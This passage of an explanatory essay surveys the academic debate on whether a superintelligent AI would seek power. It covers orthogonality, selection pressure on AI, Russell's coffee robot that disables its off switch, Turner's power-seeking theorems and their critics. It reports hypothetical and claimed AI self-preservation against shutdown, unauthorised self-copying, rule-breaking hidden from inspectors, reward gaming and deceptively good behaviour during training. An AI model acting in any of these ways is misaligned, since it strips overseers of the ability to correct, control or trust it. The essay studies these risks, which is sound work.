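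Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, and their resistance would be strongest early on, while governments and firms still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make protest and revolution less effective, and they think competing countries will be reluctant to hold back. A government frightened by unrest might even automate its police sooner. Jedlička makes a smooth decline look unlikely, but he doesn't show that people would win the conflicts he predicts.

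### Whether intelligence is power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. They say humans gained this power through technology and that AI is more technology for humans to use, so an AI's power depends largely on what people let it control.

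Some of Grace's evidence also suggests that greater intelligence may not be enough for dominance. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. Grace doubts that people are too alike for us to learn much from such comparisons, because the gap between the best and worst human chess players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

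A better reply is that a superintelligence, by definition, greatly exceeds people at making allies and running organisations as well as at the skills IQ tests measure. Members of Mensa may be no better than anyone else at making allies or running organisations. A superintelligence could also work on thousands of things at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about control is harder to answer, since an AI with no access to anything would have no power however clever it was. Gradual disempowerment is a reason to expect people to give it a great deal of access.

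Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit of what is possible. Hackenburg's results are some evidence against that prediction, but they don't refute it. Giving to charity isn't clearly against one's interests, and the AI was no better than coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

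#### Bottlenecks

Thinking faster doesn't make everything else faster. Suppose developing a drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. An AI that did all the thinking in an instant would cut the total from ten years to eight. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about institutions, which take years to reorganise around a new technology. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

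Bottlenecks like these would slow a superintelligence down and give people time to notice what it was doing, but some would slow it less than others. Software can spread in seconds, and an AI trying to gain power illegally would not wait for regulatory approval. Competition may also remove some bottlenecks, if firms and armies drop human checks to keep up with their rivals.

#### Diminishing returns

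In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, partly because good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The progress of an AI that improves itself speeds up or slows down depending on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of its ability takes a year, and each doubling lets it do research twice as fast. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, it takes three quarters as long, and any number of doublings would fit within four years. If each takes three times as much work as the last, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings in the first case, but perhaps not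 before the AI was far beyond any human.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks intelligence could go far beyond the human level. Human intelligence had little time to evolve, and much larger brains would have required wider birth canals, which would have made walking harder. Grace also guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement, but she thinks it varies by task. No intelligence can do better than a draw at noughts and crosses against a competent player, and chaotic systems such as the weather may be impossible to predict beyond a certain point.

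The second premise can be true even if Thorstad is right, because an AI needs only to be sufficiently better than humans to dominate them. AI systems that stopped improving a little above the level of the best humans might still be able to dominate if they ran in millions of copies at many times human speed.

#### Humans with AI help

People facing a superintelligence would have AI tools too. Grace writes that in 2015, an AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than a human artist, but in late 2022 it would have been hardly faster than a person using the new image generators. If people always have tools about as good as the most capable agents, the agents may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

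A person using tools is slower than an agent, though, if they have to read and approve each step. The delay matters little for one large decision but a lot in a fast-moving conflict such as a cyberattack. People could let their AI act without approval, but then they would be relying on its goals as well as its ability. Grace counts mistrust as a handicap for AI systems, since employers may pass over a system whose values they can't check. People would have the same reason to mistrust AI allies, especially copies of the system they were trying to stop.

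## Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

A superintelligence able to dominate humans might not want to. People who expect that it would often reason from our own species, which is both the most intelligent and the most powerful on Earth. Zador and LeCun think our species is a poor guide, and they trace the habit of linking intelligence with dominance to our primate past. In Scientific American, they describe intelligence as only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built in an instinct to survive. AI never went through natural selection, so it never needed that instinct.

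LeCun has kept to this view as AI has improved. In the 2023 post comparing future AI to a clever staff member, he added that the smartest people aren't the ones who dominate others, or even want to.

The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees, arguing in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being smart is different from wanting something. In 2015, he had suggested that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto machines. He wondered why so few of them expect AI to develop along female lines, with great ability to solve problems and no desire to rule anyone.

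Even if Pinker is right about where the fear comes from, it could still be justified. Someone may fear a dog only because it looks like one that bit him years ago, and the dog may still bite. The charge of projection also works best against people who think an AI would enjoy ruling, and many who fear AI don't think that.

### Clever animals and powerful people

Zador and LeCun give orangutans and elephants as examples of intelligence without dominance. Orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear ranking. The males fit less well, since male elephants often fight for access to females and male orangutans sometimes do. Zador and LeCun therefore suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Among African savanna elephants, however, older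 females generally outrank younger ones, and researchers do not attribute this difference from Asian elephants to greater intelligence.

Hens might have been a better example, since they have a pecking order and not much intelligence. Animals can evidently have either intelligence or an interest in rank without much of the other. But they all evolved by natural selection and try to stay alive, so we can learn little from them about what an AI that didn't evolve would want.

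Zador and LeCun also write that the people who seek positions of power are "rarely the smartest among us". Most of the evidence is about people who obtain such positions, and they are smarter than average, though rarely the smartest.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used tests that the Swedish military gave to almost every man in the country at age 18. Their data cover 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom later ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83 percent of men in cognitive ability. About 17 percent of these chief executives had scored in the top 4 percent, so men with scores that high were about four times as common among them as in the population, but still a small minority.

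An interview with a psychologist predicted who would become a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. The psychologist scored each conscript on qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility, and the median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 92 percent of men. Adams and colleagues derived a prediction formula that gives the interview a weight of 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. An extra centimetre of height helped a man about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

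Swedish politicians are similar. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covered all of the country's municipal politicians and national legislators, and found that they were on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the population they represented. This was not just because they came from privileged families, since the pattern held after taking family background into account.

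Intelligence is modestly related to leadership across many kinds of group. *Intelligence and leadership* (2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rises to 0.27 after a correction for samples in which people's intelligence varied unusually little. At 0.27, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would be the better leader about 59 percent of the time. The relationship was stronger when researchers measured intelligence by other people's impressions than when they used written tests, so appearing intelligent may help a leader more than actual intelligence does.

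These figures don't separate wanting power from obtaining it. A clever person may end up in charge because a board or an electorate chose them, and someone who wants to be in charge may never get the chance. More than 60,000 of the Swedish men had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive of a large company. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of society's smartest people may not want the pressure and uncertainty of the job. But that can't be the whole explanation, because about a third of the men with traits this good went into management, and 3,610 of them ran smaller companies.

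There is less evidence about the wish for power itself. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined studies of how intelligence relates to narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own benefit). They found no consistent relationship. This somewhat supports LeCun's claim that the smartest people aren't the ones who most want to dominate, although a wish for power is not quite the same as any of these traits.

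People can also gain influence without dominating anyone. In 2001 Henrich and another anthropologist, Francisco Gil-White, distinguished dominance, in which others defer out of fear, from prestige, in which they defer willingly to someone with valuable knowledge or skill. Joey Cheng and colleagues tested the distinction in 2013 by having groups of strangers solve a problem together and then rate one another. People rated as dominant and people rated as prestigious both had more influence on the group's answer, but group members liked only the prestigious ones.

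Intelligence probably helps more with prestige than with other routes to influence. A clever colleague may have a lot of influence because she is usually right, even if she would rather be left alone. An AI could likewise gain influence as people came to rely on its advice, but that wouldn't be evidence that it wanted to dominate them.

### The orthogonality thesis

Although Bostrom fears superintelligence, he agrees with LeCun and Pinker that intelligence doesn't supply its own goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. The thesis takes its name from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles, so something can move along one without moving along the other.

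If the thesis is true, a superintelligence need not want power for its own sake, but it need not be kind either. Zador and LeCun conclude that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. That is true only if people manage to give the AI the goals they have in mind, and the thesis doesn't explain how to do that. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, so someone could accept it and still think that most superintelligences would be benevolent, or that most would seek to dominate.

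Some philosophers think a superintelligence would probably, or even necessarily, be moral. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers several of their arguments. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can ask themselves whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence could too, and it should then realise that it isn't worth devoting the universe to making paperclips. Peter Railton suggests, partly because psychopaths have cognitive problems, that learning about morality and learning about the rest of the world depend on each other. If so, an AI that became very good at solving problems in general would tend to become sensitive to moral considerations too, and that sensitivity would be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities.

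Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips might write the world's best ethics papers. It could also reconsider its goal, but it would usually have no motive to change it, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

People sometimes change what they care about most, so it is fair to ask why a superintelligence wouldn't. Dung suggests that people's final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. This leaves out a lot, since people also convert to religions and come to care about the suffering of strangers. His better answer is that humans and AI systems are very different, and the process that gives an AI its goals may be separate from its reasoning in a way that has no parallel in people.

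Olle Häggström describes how a superintelligence might turn out to be moral, drawing on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of morality. Suppose that there are objective moral truths and that it is possible to know them. Suppose also that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, a view called moral internalism. A superintelligence would then know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them. Objective moral truths and internalism both have considerable support among metaethicists, with about 65 percent accepting or leaning towards the first in a 2020 survey and about 41 percent the second.

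Dung thinks this argument misunderstands internalism. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice but never feel any inclination to follow it. They say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, and perhaps uses the word "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. They can say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, though this wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

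Dung draws some practical evidence from reinforcement learning that a system's goals can vary independently of its abilities. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have found ways to collect points without playing as their designers intended, for example by going round in circles indefinitely. But Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence. His evidence also depends on treating the reward as the system's final goal, which it need not be.

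### Could selection make AI selfish?

Zador and LeCun's argument depends on AI having escaped natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI won't escape it for long, because natural selection can happen without genes or bodies. It requires that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI meets all three conditions, since there are many different systems, developers base new ones on old ones, and firms copy whatever succeeds.

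Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at the expense of others, whatever it intends. He gives the example of lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mothers will mate again sooner. A lion that cared for all cubs equally would leave fewer of its own. Hendrycks expects competition between firms to have a similar effect on AI. One firm might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm tells its agent not to get caught. The agent with the looser instructions has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other firms will copy it.

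As an invented example, suppose that 1 percent of AI agents are willing to break rules for profit, and that in each generation firms make 10 percent more copies of a rule-breaker than of an honest agent. The rule-breakers would outnumber the honest agents after 49 generations. In humans, 49 generations would take more than a thousand years, but Hendrycks thinks that several generations of AI could eventually fit into a few minutes.

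The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but most breeds are friendly because breeders don't let aggressive dogs have puppies. Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Suppose inspectors find and delete a fifth of the rule-breakers from the earlier example in every generation. That more than cancels the rule-breakers' advantage (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88), so they die out.

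Boudry and Friederich argue that nobody wants an AI that turns on its owner. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might want AI that is good at killing. They expect markets to help, because customers prefer safe products. Flying became much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, and the shorter version of *The Selfish Machine* notes that the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But plane crashes are public and harm the airline's own customers. If an AI made money for its owner by deceiving other people, customers might never find out, and the owner might not mind.

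An AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an AI that was already selfish would want to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer if hiding has to be deliberate. But a moth that looks like a dead leaf fools birds without intending to, because it descends from moths that birds failed to notice. If inspectors caught only 5 percent of a certain kind of rule-breaker, that kind's share of the population would keep growing (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045). Starting from 1 percent of all agents, it would become the majority after 105 generations, whether or not any of the agents meant to hide.

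In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly warned that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will select for whatever helps an AI escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They also think the comparison with dogs is misleading, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but developers are breeding AI for intelligence, which makes it better at deceiving people and escaping them.

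Müller and his co-authors distinguish between breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which AI systems copy themselves and compete without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees that the distinction matters but argues that the world is further from the dangerous ecosystem scenarios than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that some AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and that others have broken into computers and made unauthorised copies there. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but argue that the behaviour could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They add that even careful breeders can test only how an AI behaves, and that tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

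Boudry responds to the point about testing that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. This is true, but a breeder who misjudged a dog risked at worst a bad bite. The two sides are closer on policy than they seem. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves, and he and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs would be very dangerous if they competed for survival outside human control.

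So natural selection could give AI the kind of instincts that Zador and LeCun say it lacks. This would happen most easily after people had lost control of which AI systems were copied, and by then they would already be in trouble. Natural selection is a weaker reason to expect such instincts in the first superintelligence, if a company had only just built it.

### The robot that fetches coffee

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the main mistake of people who fear AI is to assume that machines have goals in the way that animals do. He describes an animal's goals as a bundle of drives that it can't set aside, tied to a sense of self and a deep urge to stay alive. The goals that people program into machines are narrow and depend on the context, and he sees no self behind them. A language model, for example, does nothing until someone prompts it.

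An AI agent given a long task may have a reason to finish it even if it has no sense of self. *Instrumental succession* points out that the usual arguments for expecting an AI to protect itself depend on the AI having either some existing self-interest or a fixed final goal. When Russell challenged LeCun in 2019, he relied only on a fixed goal.

Russell challenged Zador and LeCun's article in a public online discussion, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. However small the chance that the human will interfere, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button.

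LeCun replied that the robot would have no more reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add more safeguards if it misbehaved. If these failed, he said, they could build a second machine just to stop the first, and with similar computing power the specialised machine would always win. He also argued that goals an agent adopts only as a means to other goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate.

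Zador doubted that attacking people would be the robot's best plan outside Russell's model. People might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough to have nothing to fear could use a gentler method, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

The participants also discussed whether people actually give powerful machines bad goals. LeCun said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped trying to maximize clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this supported his view, because it meant Facebook had given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting an AI's goals right, but that Russell was not, given the stakes.

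Russell told Zador that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to prevent. He also said that the argument that nobody needs to build emotions such as a love of power into a machine missed the point. His robot had no such emotions and no survival instinct, but it had a reason to stay switched on because it couldn't fetch the coffee otherwise.

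## Why power is useful for many different goals

A robot that waters plants or writes poems has the same reason to stay switched on as Russell's coffee robot. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that even if we know nothing about an advanced AI's final goals, we should expect it to try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources.

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard definition in 2012. In the wording that Tarsney quotes, an instrumental value is convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom's list of such values, which Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, sets out, has five items. They are easiest to understand for a particular machine, say one whose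 only final goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible:

- Self-preservation helps because a destroyed machine calculates nothing.
- Goal preservation helps because a machine that someone has reprogrammed to play chess will stop calculating digits.
- Cognitive enhancement might let the machine find a faster method.
- Technological advancement could give it better chips.
- Resource acquisition would give it more chips, and the electricity to run them.

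A machine whose goal was to make paperclips could use all five as well. Power isn't on the list, and Tarsney notes that Omohundro and Bostrom say little explicitly about it. Later writers made it central because most of the items are ways to get or keep the ability to influence what happens.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all need to refuel sometimes. But a driver who is two streets from home with half a tank doesn't need petrol. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources or invent something, your milk would arrive later. Bostrom's definition allows for such exceptions because it covers a wide range of goals, not all goals.

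The definition also moves from what would be useful to what agents will probably pursue. Gallow objects that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI might likewise find power useful but not worth what it would have to give up to get it. The first question, though, is whether power really is useful for most goals, and several people have tried to prove that it is.

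### Counting rewards

Zador and LeCun think people expect AI to seek power because they imagine it as human. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to show mathematically that the expectation doesn't depend on AI resembling humans. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states. In each state, an agent chooses among actions that lead to other states. A reward function, R, gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each step it is in that state. The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying them by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now.

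Turner and colleagues assume that the agent is optimal, which means that it always earns the largest total it possibly could. They write this total as V*(s, γ) for an agent that starts in state s. The power of a state is then how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't change that reward. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, since otherwise power would grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

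Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, because the one reward available there is 1/2 on average. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, its power is 2/3, because the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11. The agent's power grows with its options, whatever it turns out to want.

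Optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, as a simplified example shows. A robot in a corridor can press its own off switch or go through a door that leads to a kitchen, a workshop and a library. It will stay forever wherever it ends up, and it is so patient that only the reward for that final state matters. If the rewards for the four end states are independent random numbers, each state has the same chance of having the highest. Shutdown is therefore best one time in four, and otherwise the robot goes through the door. With 99 rooms behind the door, it would switch itself off one time in a hundred.

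Turner and colleagues start with any reward function, not necessarily a random one, and count its permutations, which are the ways of assigning the same numbers to different states. For example, if shutdown is worth 10, the kitchen 5, the workshop 3 and the library 0, the robot switches itself off. But only 6 of the 24 ways to assign these numbers give shutdown the 10. In the other 18, the robot goes through the door.

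This is what "most reward functions" means in their theorems. For every reward function R, the following must hold:

(permutations of R that favour the door) ≥ (permutations of R that favour shutdown)

So "most" can mean exactly half, although Turner and colleagues also prove when the count is not always a tie. The proof pairs up reward functions. If the futures available through the door include a copy of the futures available by pressing the switch, with different states in the same arrangement, then swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours the switch into one that favours the door. Each reward function that favours the switch has its own partner that favours the door, so the first group can never outnumber the second.

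Turner and colleagues use this method to prove that states with more options have at least as much power on most reward functions, and that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal. These results hold for any γ, but they require the larger set of futures to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, a condition that is hard for a real environment to meet. A further result needs less symmetry but applies only to an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends not to stay in any given state forever if it could settle in others. Designers often represent shutdown as a state with no way out, so the agent tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost ends the game, while escaping leaves thousands of other outcomes within reach. Escaping is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

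The theorem also applies to states other than death. For example, a robot tends not to stay forever in one particular spot in the middle of a room, though it may well pass through it. In some environments, gaining power is a detour for most goals, and Turner and colleagues construct one. Because their measure of power is an average over goals, a state can score high by being extremely useful for a few goals, even if it is useless for most. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

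### Dreamland

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of the theorems. It separates the claim that power is useful from stronger claims about what agents will do to get it. One of its objections is that the danger would be too easy to fix, because designers could replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent could move around freely but never leave.

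In the illustration, suppose that Dreamland replaces the off switch and has nine states. The robot could now end up in any of twelve states, nine of them in Dreamland. If the states' rewards are independent random numbers, the best state is in Dreamland three times in four. The same counting that led the robot to avoid shutdown now usually leads it into Dreamland, where it is trapped.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, people can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same, they can no longer infer anything about shutdown from the number of states.

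The second reply is surely right, but it weakens the argument somewhat. A robot that doesn't care which sheep it counts gives all nine Dreamland states the same reward. Dreamland then gets one random reward and the three rooms get one each, so Dreamland is best one time in four, just like the off switch. But a robot might also not care which room it is in. It would then give all three rooms the same reward, and Dreamland would be best half the time. The result depends on which differences the robot cares about, and we can't determine that by counting states.

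A defender of the theorems has good reason to think that most useful AI systems would do better outside Dreamland. But this reason depends on knowing something about the systems' goals, and the theorems were supposed to hold without that knowledge. Companies build AI to sell things, write software and cure diseases, which are all goals about the world outside Dreamland. To an AI built to cure diseases, every state in Dreamland is equally good, because no diseases get cured in any of them, while the states outside differ a lot.

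### What permutations say about real agents

Thorstad's other objection is that facts about permuted values tell us little about an agent's actual values. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the road, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. This does not show that Thorstad is likely to commit a crime, or that he is lucky not to have been born a murderer.

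Counting the possible sets of values would matter if he could easily have ended up with a different one. He thinks he couldn't, because he learned his values in a reasonably good environment, and he expects much the same of an intelligent AI with reasonably good training. He says such an AI wouldn't need anything close to perfect moral learning to see that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

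Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they argue that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage a bad kind of power-seeking.

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It considers any way of making decisions that has adjustable settings. A decision-maker of this kind is retargetable if, for every setting that leads to death, several changes to the setting lead to survival instead. If there are always n such changes, and no two of them produce the same new setting, at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. For example, a dial with six positions might make Pac-Man run into the ghost on position 1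 and escape on the other five. Most positions keep Pac-Man alive, even though the dial isn't optimizing anything. A Pac-Man that ran into the ghost at every setting would not be retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, because people want to train AI for many different tasks. That seems right, and it makes the result relevant to systems that are far from optimal. It doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, though, because the other possible targets make no difference if the people training the AI never choose them.

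Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to answering him, because they count only the goals that an agent might have after training. They give the example of CoinRun, a game in which an agent learned to reach a coin at the end of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Both "get the coin" and "get to the end" had fitted everything it did in training. Their argument goes like this:

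1. Training restricts how an agent values the states it visits, but not how it values states that it never visits.
2. Shuffling the values of the unvisited states would therefore make no difference to anything the agent did in training. All the shuffled goals fit its training equally well.
3. Suppose the agent then faces a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it knows. It can shut down, or it can carry on to any of n states that it can return to again and again.
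4. For each goal that favours shutdown, there are n shuffled goals that favour carrying on. Each one comes from swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of the n states.

Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of states to return to. With three such states, that is at least three quarters.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. The agent must learn a goal, be patient, and face a situation completely unlike its training. Rewards also can't be negative. This matters because, in their model, an agent collects the reward for shutting down only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. An agent that lost a point at every step would therefore do best to shut down as soon as possible.

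Thorstad would dispute the assumption that training picks at random from the goals that fit it. His own behaviour so far is compatible with a goal of robbing the next old lady he meets, but he isn't going to rob her. People apply what they have learned to new cases fairly sensibly, and Thorstad expects the same of a system that has learned from text on nearly every subject. He notes that the well-known examples of agents learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems. One of these learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected the keys and ignored the chests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, easily explained to him why this would be a mistake. That is some evidence that better systems will generalise better, but an AI can understand what people want without caring about it, as Dung argues about morality.

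Training might even favour goals that make power useful, rather than select at random from the goals that would produce good behaviour in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an AI with a misaligned goal that behaves well because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour earns high rewards, which strengthen the goal that motivated it. The argument explains how such a goal could survive training, but it is less useful for estimating how likely the AI is to acquire the goal in the first place.

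### Four kinds of power

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to an agent that adds up rewards over time. Tarsney's are more general because they apply to any agent that maximizes expected utility. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 50 percent chance of tea, 30 percent of coffee and 20 percent of juice. An agent has more power if it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from.

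Tarsney then asks what a random agent would choose. The agent could have any utility function that doesn't value all outcomes equally, and it is equally likely to assign a given utility to any outcome. If it values two options equally, it picks one at random. He gives four definitions of when one position has more power than another, and proves a proposition about each.

| Kind of power | A position has more of it if | Does a random agent choose the position with more? |
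|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery that the other position offers, and others too | More likely than not (Proposition 1) |
| Interiority | it offers all the other position's lotteries, with room to adjust each of them in every direction | Certainly (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | it meets the test for inclusion once some outcomes have changed places | At least as likely as not (Proposition 3) |
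| Permuted interiority | it meets the test for interiority once some outcomes have changed places | More likely than not (Proposition 4) |

Inclusion means that one choice offers everything another does and more, as when one café serves only tea and a second serves tea and coffee. An agent that prefers coffee goes to the second café. One that prefers tea can get it at either, so it picks at random. If agents' preferences are random and none likes both drinks equally, three quarters of them choose the second café.

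A drinks machine that serves tea, coffee or juice with a probability of one third each can illustrate interiority. A second machine also lets the agent move a few percent of the probability from any drink to any other. Every agent that prefers one drink to another can use this to slightly improve its chances of getting a drink it prefers, so all such agents choose the second machine. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may give an agent roughly this kind of power, because they improve its chances of achieving whatever it is trying to do.

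Inclusion and interiority can't compare a position that gives control over tea with one that gives control over coffee. The permuted versions can, because they consider only how much control an agent has, not which outcomes it controls. But agents do care which outcomes they control. Suppose one machine gives tea with probability 1/2, coffee 1/3 and juice 1/6. A second machine has two settings. One swaps the chances of tea and coffee, and the other gives coffee with probability 2/3 and tea and juice 1/6 each. The second machine has more power by permuted inclusion. Yet every agent that prefers tea to coffee chooses the first machine, and every agent that prefers coffee to tea would choose the second even if it had only the first of its settings, so adding the other setting doesn't change any agent's choice of machine.

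Permuted interiority avoids this problem by requiring room to adjust in every direction. This leads some agents, but not all, to choose the more adjustable option when they would otherwise have chosen the less adjustable one. For example, a devoted tea drinker will still prefer a machine that nearly always serves tea to an adjustable one that nearly always serves coffee.

Gallow warns that results like these can be empty. If power just means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so is any object or ability you get for free, even birthday candles. Tarsney grants that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary, but he thinks they have consequences that aren't. One is that any agent with a preference among outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to move to a position with more power, in the sense of interiority.

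The propositions also support some of Bostrom's list. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. A surviving agent could get nearly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it could also choose many others. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it.

In practice, most choices involve giving something up. Someone who moves from Leeds to London for a job gains new options but loses some they had in Leeds, so neither city offers everything the other does. Tarsney accepts that we can rarely, if ever, rank real options by inclusion or interiority.

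#### Why no measure of power works for every agent

It would help to have a measure of power that could rank any two positions. Tarsney's Proposition 5 is that no complete ranking can predict what random agents will choose, unless we know more about how they come to have their goals. His proof uses one choice, which is easiest to follow with three outcomes. The agent must take one of two powers:

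- It can eliminate one outcome, which leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each.
- It can boost one outcome to a probability of 3/5, which leaves the other two with 1/5 each.

An agent that is easy to please might value the three outcomes at 0, 1 and 1. Its expected utility is 1 if it eliminates the bad outcome and 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 if it boosts one of the good ones, so it prefers to eliminate the bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please might value the outcomes at 1, 0 and 0. Its expected utility is 1/2 if it eliminates a bad outcome and 3/5 if it boosts the good one, so it prefers to boost the good outcome.

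Most random agents will choose to eliminate if nearly all of them are easy to please, and to boost if nearly all are hard to please. Both cases fit Tarsney's description of a random agent, since neither favours any particular outcome. So neither eliminating nor boosting can be ranked first for both populations.

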